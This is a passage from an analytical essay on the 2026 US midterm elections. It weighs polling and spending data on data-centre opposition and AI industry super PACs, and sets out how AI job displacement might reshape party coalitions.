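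The low figures can also mislead. A woman in Ohio who thinks a new data centre has raised her electricity bill might name the cost of living as her most important issue, but also say yes when asked whether data centres were a major factor in her vote. Both answers could be honest even if she would still have voted for Brown had nobody proposed the data centre, so pollsters can't tell from either one whether the issue changed her vote.

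Data centres decided Brown's race only if they led about 2.5% of voters to switch from Husted to him, since each switch moves the margin by two votes. That would be nearly everyone in a group the size of NBC's 3%, and many of those people were probably going to vote for Brown anyway. But voters who ranked the issue lower could also have switched, and Ohioans may have cared more about it than the country as a whole. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. The issue could more easily have decided a closer race, but it can't explain much of a national landslide.

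### Did voters punish AI's supporters?

The morning after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republican incumbents known to have lost by then were AI boosters. Its AI Policy Scorecard rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), using voting records and public statements.

That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters, and Newsweek's article doesn't give the share of boosters among all Republican incumbents. Suppose 200 House Republicans stood for re-election.

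| Boosters among all 200 (assumed) | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 87% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

If 60% of the Republicans were AI boosters, boosters were much more likely to lose than the others. If 87% were, boosters were no more likely to lose. At 80%, boosters still lost more often, but 15 Republicans picked at random would include at least 13 boosters about 40% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

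The real share of boosters among the losers was probably high. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, although an average can't be converted into a share of boosters. NOTUS separately classified more than 250 members' views on AI and found them strikingly partisan. Republicans were the party losing seats, so anything most Republicans shared was bound to be common among the losers.

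The defeated members were also disproportionately from competitive districts. Gabe Evans of Colorado and Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, both on Newsweek's list of boosters, had won by less than a percentage point in 2024. They would have been vulnerable in a bad year for Republicans even if they had never mentioned AI.

Newsweek says that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. It seems to reach 60% by adding Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom it counts because the AI industry donated to her campaign, not because of her score. One of the two boosters it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for the Senate, not a senator.

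Republicans who turned against data centres also lost. Greg Abbott lost the Texas governorship after pausing new connections to the state's grid, and Husted lost after sponsoring legislation to stop data centres from raising other customers' bills. They may have changed position too late for voters to believe them, or their party may have mattered more than their position.

### Bills, water or jobs?

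Electricity bills were the main complaint about data centres. In TrueDot's poll, 23% named higher bills as their chief worry, followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). Job loss is only one possible harm from AI, so probably well under 15% were worried mainly about jobs. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also emphasises utility costs, along with pollution.

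Opposition to data centres also depended on distance more than you would expect if voters were worried about jobs. Stockton University found that New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. An accountant can lose work to AI wherever the data centre is, but the building's noise, water use and size affect only the people nearby.

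The ballot measures fit this explanation. The restrictive side averaged about 80% in votes on whether people wanted data centres or on a specific project, but only 51% on measures that proposed a general planning procedure without mentioning data centres.

Distrust also played a part. In TrueDot's poll, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called the buildings "soulless" and complained that "nobody actually works" there. The second complaint is about how few jobs a data centre creates for local people, which is different from fearing that its software will replace them.

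Some people at the webinar had heard fears about displacement first-hand. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said younger union members in Michigan were worried about the careers they were starting. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, had heard similar fears from skilled programmers among his students. He also thinks that wider anxiety about AI affects how people see data centres. If so, local complaints about data centres are harder to separate from worries about work than the polls suggest. Candidates can campaign much more easily on blocking a data centre than on helping displaced workers. When the moderator asked what politicians could offer these workers, Mamo said he didn't think there was a robust set of answers yet.

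### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors mostly spent through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. These groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The $250 million total in many headlines also includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto groups, not AI groups, spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate.

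The AI industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, whose main donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Each network supported candidates in both parties.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Fortune (2026) reports that groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million supporting him, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future's attacks may also have helped make Bores famous.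 One of his supporters told Axios that he had been polling in single figures before they began.

Leading the Future did better in early Republican primaries. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) lists wins in March for Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Supporting candidates who will win anyway improves a group's record and can earn it their goodwill, but their wins don't show that the money changed any votes.

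The table lists AI spending in competitive races, based mainly on results compiled in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI-related spending | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from Leading the Future's network | Lost |
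| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall, including an ad from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
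| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from a group favouring regulation | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary, from Public First | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary, from Public First | Won |

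The Republican lost eight of these nine races, whether the money came from groups that wanted more regulation or less. Party therefore explains the results better than positions on AI do. South Carolina is the most likely example of a backlash, because the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and the industry's support for Graham made the nickname easier to believe. But Andrews also attacked Graham over the cost of living, and Republicans lost Senate races in other conservative states where AI groups spent far less.

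The money clearly didn't buy the industry popularity. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI spending on politics wasn't working.

### A swing, a new issue or a realignment?

Most of the result looks like a swing. Voters were unhappy about prices, corruption and a war, and they turned against the party in power almost everywhere. Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by 5 November, with some races undecided. They gained 308 in 2018, during Trump's first term, and he won back the White House in 2024.

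Data centres hardly featured in the 2024 campaign but were a notable issue in 2026. They gave people a way to vote against rising bills, which voters can rarely do directly. But an issue realigns parties only if it moves people from one to the other, and this one mostly didn't. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes. If both parties now promise to restrict data centres, the issue will give voters even less reason to switch.

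The midterms also can't show whether job displacement will cause a realignment, because the campaign debate over AI was mostly about where to build data centers and who should pay for their electricity. Support for a data center moratorium doesn't show which party would help a bookkeeper who lost her job to AI.

Researchers could test whether any shift in votes lasted by comparing Wilmington with similar Ohio towns where nobody has proposed a data centre, much as V. O. Key compared Somerville with Ashfield. If Wilmington moved further towards the Democrats than those towns in 2026 and the gap remains in 2032, the fight over data centres may have changed party loyalties. To test the effect of lost work, researchers would need to compare suburbs that have many office workers exposed to AI with otherwise similar suburbs that have few.

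## Which new coalitions are possible, and what would hold them together?

Commentators have proposed four main ways that AI could affect party coalitions, the social groups a party depends on for votes. Threatened professionals could join manual workers in a left-wing populism. Opponents of AI companies could unite across party lines. The right could keep its manual workers while office jobs in Democratic cities disappear. Or the existing parties could take up the issue and keep roughly their current voters. So far the evidence best fits this last outcome, partly because the groups that AI affects want different things from government.

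### What each group would gain or lose

The table below is based on what people in each group do, earn and own, not on polls. It assumes that restricting AI would slow its use at work.

| Group | Restricting AI | Taxing AI | Basic income | Building data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior office workers | Gain, because firms have more reason to hire them | Gain if the money pays for jobs or training | Gain, though it replaces little of a salary | Little work for them, and cheaper AI may replace them |
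| Senior professionals | Safer jobs but weaker tools | Lose a little through dearer tools | Lose while employed if income taxes pay for it | Gain from cheaper AI if they keep their jobs |
| Building trades | Lose if companies build fewer data centres | Gain if the money funds other construction | Roughly break even | Gain for as long as the building lasts |
| Care workers | Little direct effect | Gain if the money pays for care | Gain, because their pay is low | Little effect, apart from possibly higher electricity bills |
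| Public employees | Safer jobs, but less help with paperwork | Gain if it supports public budgets | Gain income, but cash might replace services they provide | Gain where data centres pay local taxes |
| Shareholders and pensioners | Lose if AI shares fall | Lose some profit | Gain as recipients, lose if taxes on capital pay for it | Gain if the investment pays off |

Restricting AI sets office workers against electricians, but taxing it could unite more of these groups if the government spends the money on things they want. *Why We Need to Tax AI* (Warren, 2026) calls for both the tax and investment in people. Greg Casar's token tax would fund housing, infrastructure and elder care, so it offers something to builders, care workers and people who have lost office jobs.

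A tax on AI companies would mainly hurt shareholders, but many workers are shareholders too. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* (2026) warns that a collapse in AI investment could wipe out retirement accounts. A teacher might therefore want AI companies taxed to fund her school, but also want their shares to keep rising until she retires.

The effect of a basic income depends on who pays for it. Suppose the government pays every adult $12,000 a year, funded by an extra 15% tax on earnings. Anyone earning under $80,000 gains. A care worker on $35,000 comes out $6,750 ahead, an electrician on $90,000 loses $1,500, and a lawyer on $180,000 loses $15,000. If the lawyer loses her job, the payment replaces only a fifteenth of her salary, so she has little reason to support it whether or not she is employed. If AI companies paid instead, all three workers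 would gain unless they owned enough shares in those companies to lose more than they received.

Care workers could matter more to a new coalition than they do in most forecasts. Health care and social assistance accounted for 124,000 of the 130,000 jobs the United States added in January 2026 (UnHerd, 2026). Britain's Labour Party also grew out of industries that were hiring. But many care workers work alone in other people's homes, which makes them harder to unionise, and a strike would hurt their patients first.

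### Professionals and manual workers on the left

Populism sets "the people" against a corrupt elite, and a left populism needs voters to see that elite as economic. Meyerson (2026), in *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift in American Politics?*, argues that Americans are starting to do so. In his account, Americans of the late nineteenth century blamed robber barons, and anger at economic elites later powered the New Deal. After the Second World War, the right redirected that anger at liberal officials and intellectuals, whom George Wallace called "pointy-headed bureaucrats". Meyerson thinks the technology industry's new oligarchs are turning that anger back towards the rich.

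Robert Reich, a former Democratic labor secretary, makes a similar case in The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026). He calls AI "Exhibit A" for people who think the system is rigged, and notes that workers' share of the economy fell from over 65% in 1947 to a record low of 52.9% in mid-2026. Workers have reason to be angry about that fall, but most of it came before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence that AI is responsible. Conor Lynch, in Jacobin's *As Trump’s Coalition Breaks, Can the Left Pick Up the Pieces?* (2026), thinks the left could win over workers who have lost faith in Trump.

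Making economics more important would not automatically unite these voters. Take the factory worker from the first section, who favours redistribution (−0.6) but is culturally conservative (+0.4). She votes left when economics carries more than 0.4 of the weight in her decision. Now add a culturally liberal professional (−0.5) who mildly favours free markets (+0.3). If *w* is the weight on economics, she votes right when

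0.3·*w* − 0.5·(1 − *w*) > 0,

which means when *w* is above 0.625. Both women vote left only if the weight is between 0.4 and 0.625. Below that range the left loses the factory worker, and above it the left loses the professional.

AI could remove the upper limit by changing what the professional wants. If fear for her job moved her economic score from +0.3 to −0.1, she would vote left however much weight she put on economics. These scores are invented, but they illustrate why the left-populist argument depends on professionals coming to support redistribution more, as well as becoming angrier at technology companies. In western Europe, Lall found that exposed workers supported redistribution less because they expected to gain from AI.

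The two groups also buy each other's work. A roofer who pays $800 for legal advice may be delighted if AI provides it for almost nothing, but supporting a campaign to protect lawyers from AI would mean continuing to pay the $800.

#### Did the midterms bring workers back?

Noah (2026), in *Developing! The Democrats Are (Almost) the Working-Class Party Again*, sees important Democratic gains among working-class voters in November 2026. Abbott (2026), in *The Democratic Coalition Still Has a Class Problem*, thinks the party still lags badly with them. Both use education as a rough measure of class, but two sets of early estimates differ on it. Most of the figures below come from Abbott, and the rest are calculated from those by subtraction.

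| Source | Democratic margin, graduates | Democratic margin, no degree | Gap in 2026 | Gap in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +26 | +4 | 22 | 28 |
| AP | +26 | −5 | 31 | 27 |

The sources agree about graduates and disagree only about voters without degrees. Abbott's original version in Jacobin, published two days after the election, used only the AP figures and concluded that the class divide had grown. But a different polling organisation ran the AP survey in 2026, and that switch could easily account for a four-point change. The Times estimates are somewhat more convincing because they also draw on precinct results and turnout records, though neither set is final.

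Even the Times figures don't show how many people changed party. Abbott cites an estimate by Blue Rose Research that 56% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters turned out in 2026, compared with 47% of Trump's. Harris had about 75 million voters and Trump about 77 million. If everyone who voted both times had stayed with the same party, Democrats would have led among them by 42 million to 36 million. That lead of about 7 points, after a loss by 1.5 in 2024, would be a large swing without any realignment. Abbott reports that the AP data imply a smaller turnout effect of about 5 points.

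Abbott expects the missing Republicans to return in 2028, but he also says they vote mainly when Trump is a candidate. Trump won't be one, so it isn't clear that they will return.

Left populism has its strongest case when it assigns blame, since AI executives are rich, visible and open about replacing workers. But Saunders cites a November 2025 poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor in which seven of the largest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34 points, compared with −2 for "Big Tech" as a category. People may dislike the industry and still like the companies whose products they use, although the poll was taken before most of the 2026 protests.

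The coalition's greatest weakness would be organisation, because young people whom firms never hired would struggle to organise among themselves, let alone with the manual workers they would need as allies. The Democratic Party is also weak. Only the party and Iran were more unpopular than AI in a March 2026 NBC poll cited by the New Statesman (2026).

### An alliance across party lines

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for human control over AI, organised the event. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

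The other speakers included Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's leader, and two Republicans, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Chip Roy. The assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations to press for state laws from January, according to World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026). NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026) reports that religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended. Many of these people want stricter rules for AI companies for reasons unrelated to work.

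Supporters of a cross-party alliance think the division between left and right no longer fits. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative advocate of free markets argues that the real divide is between citizens and the systems that control them. A writer in UnHerd imagines "Humanists" opposing "Tech Accelerationists". The Nation (2026) compares the revolt against data centres to the nineteenth-century Populists' fight with railroad and oil companies.

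People from both parties already cooperate on the issue of data centres. Brookings describes data centres as a proxy for wider concerns about AI, including jobs. But in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry that focusing on the buildings hides the larger problem of AI companies' power.

The speakers in Washington disagreed as soon as they turned to remedies. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from all American chips and technology. Doing both would be very hard, because China would have little reason to sign a treaty with a country that was trying to block its access to technology.

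Saunders sees the same pattern in Congress and the federal agencies. Josh Hawley and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under Joe Biden, both attack the power of technology companies, but Khan sued to stop mergers, while Hawley has focused on websites' legal liability and on banning TikTok. Compensation would probably divide the alliance further, since Republicans such as Roy usually oppose new taxes and welfare spending.

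Some supporters would also refuse to share a platform. The World Socialist Web Site called the event an alliance between union leaders and "the fascist right". It is a small and hostile publication, but a union member whose family fears deportation might reach a similar conclusion about Bannon.

A cross-party alliance could change the law without realigning the parties. The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol in the early twentieth century, supported "dry" candidates from either party, so its supporters didn't have to change party. Congress passed the Prohibition amendment in 1917, and the states ratified it in January 1919.

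The same could happen with AI. The alliance has people to blame and is beginning to organise, but if each party has its own opponents of AI, worried voters can stay with the party they already support. For a realignment, the politicians who oppose AI would have to gather in one party and their opponents in the other, or form a new party. American voting rules make a new party very difficult, and party leaders have resisted the alliance's demands. The Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

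### A right that keeps manual workers

Leicht expects Republicans to present AI as a trade of some office jobs for manual work building AI infrastructure. Because workers exposed to AI tend to be young, urban and Democratic, Republicans could treat the losses as other people's problem. Some Republican voters might even enjoy seeing professionals in coastal cities lose what Leicht calls "bullshit jobs". The message would also fit Trump's defense of tariffs as a way to bring back manufacturing.

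The article from the Chinese journal *Contemporary American Review*, republished by 凤凰网, bases its prediction of a conservative cycle on a three-step process: new technology changes who gains and loses, those gains and losses change what voters want, and parties respond with policies that tie those voters to them. It argues that the Republicans are doing this by combining light regulation of AI with more active industrial and employment policy, while the Democrats' response is incoherent.

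The midterm results went against that prediction, although a party can lose one election during a long period of dominance. The article also argues that AI's political effects depend on how fast the technology spreads, how unequal its benefits are and whether each party's policies work. Its claim about Democratic incoherence holds up less well, because Democrats have since introduced most of the federal bills to help displaced workers.

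There isn't enough construction work to make up for the lost jobs. The whole American construction industry employs about eight million people, fewer than the 9.3 million jobs in the Tufts forecast. Few laid-off accountants could quickly become electricians, and most construction jobs at a data centre end when the building opens. Leicht doesn't think the numbers have to match, because a politician can campaign on a few well-publicised building projects. That may work while job losses are small or far away.

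Dismissing job losses will work less well for Republicans if AI mainly replaces clerks and sales staff, because the losses would then fall on their own voters' households. A pipefitter may earn more from data centre work while his wife loses her job in a payroll office.

The right would also split over technology companies. Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, treats the December 2024 dispute over H-1B visas, which let firms hire skilled foreign workers, as a test run for this split. Trump's populist supporters wanted to protect American workers, while his allies in the technology industry wanted to recruit the best people from anywhere. The industry largely prevailed at first, but in September 2025 Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B applications. A fight over AI would be harder to settle, because one side fears mass job loss and the other thinks slowing AI down would be disastrous.

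Financial Times columnist Edward Luce, cited in The Nation (2025), thinks Trump has already neglected his blue-collar base for Silicon Valley. Leicht sees a related difficulty in that a party in government usually gets the blame for job losses during its term, so Republicans may find it easier to make this argument after they lose the White House.

If the right kept its manual workers, the existing alignment would mostly continue. A realignment would also require another group to move, such as the building trades' remaining Democrats.

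### Parties that absorb the issue

Pennsylvania shows how quickly parties can take up a new complaint. Both candidates for governor in 2026 initially supported data centres. By August the Republican, Stacy Garrity, was calling for a moratorium, and the Democrat, Josh Shapiro, had tightened the rules and was calling data centres "bullies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A voter who cared only about data centres could have been fairly comfortable with either candidate. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes politicians from both parties turning against technology companies over other issues too, including social media and phones in schools.

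Saunders's view that voters sort themselves by their existing beliefs gives a reason to expect this to continue. Most people with strong views on regulation are already in the party that shares them, so few would have to move. He also found that AI divided politicians, donors and policy experts within each party much more clearly than it divided voters.

Corporate money could help keep both parties where they are. In Jacobin's *Tech Capital Is Dominating American Politics* (2025), the political scientist Thomas Ferguson argues that big business dominates both parties, and that the technology industry's move towards the Republicans has sweeping implications for Democrats too. Reich likewise thinks both parties long avoided attacking the corporate elites who paid for their campaigns. The 2026 election weakens this explanation a little, because many candidates attacked data centres despite the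 technology industry's spending.

A party that absorbs the issue of AI job losses could still end up with different voters. A governor can pause a data centre without raising anyone's taxes, but replacing the incomes of millions of people would be enormously expensive, and a party that promised to do it would have to choose who paid. That choice could drive away senior professionals or shareholders, much as the Democrats' support for free silver drove away factory workers in 1896.

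The parties might also fail to respond, leaving voters attached to neither. A writer in UnHerd fears that AI will break up old coalitions faster than new ones can form. This is plausible because Kurer found that routine workers tended to stop voting after losing their jobs. Both parties' coalitions would then shrink, and neither would gain the people who left.

For now, absorption depends on the fewest conditions. It doesn't require displaced workers to organise or anyone to change party, and few voters rank AI as the country's biggest problem. Much larger job losses would be most likely to end it, especially if only one party offered people an income they could live on.

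### Signs to look for

The signs below are more specific to these outcomes than a Democratic or Republican victory in 2028. Either party could win because of prices, a war or an unpopular opponent, so its victory wouldn't distinguish between the outcomes.

| Outcome | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Left populism | Democrats keep their 2026 gains among voters without degrees in 2028, and threatened professionals become more favourable to redistribution | The education gap returns to its 2024 size or grows |
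| Cross-party alliance | Congress passes binding limits on AI at work against the wishes of both parties' leaders | Its members vote along party lines once a bill says who pays |
| Right keeps manual workers | Republicans gain in places with a lot of data-centre construction, compared with similar places without it | Clerks and sales staff without degrees leave the Republicans where office jobs shrink |
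| Absorption | Exposed workers change party no more often than other people through 2028 | Exposed workers move disproportionately to one party and stay there in 2032 |

Some of these signs could be misleading. If the education gap narrows because graduates leave the Democrats, that would be evidence against a left populism, even though a narrower gap would otherwise seem to support one. Data-centre construction could attract workers from elsewhere, so a county might become more Republican without existing residents changing their minds. Surveys would have to follow the same people over time to rule this out.

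The cross-party alliance faces the earliest test, when state legislatures meet in January 2027. Politicians in both parties already support limits on data centres, so passing them would be weak evidence that the alliance can hold. A bill making employers pay into a fund when they replace staff with AI would be a harder test, because Sanders's supporters would probably like it but many of Bannon's might call it a tax.
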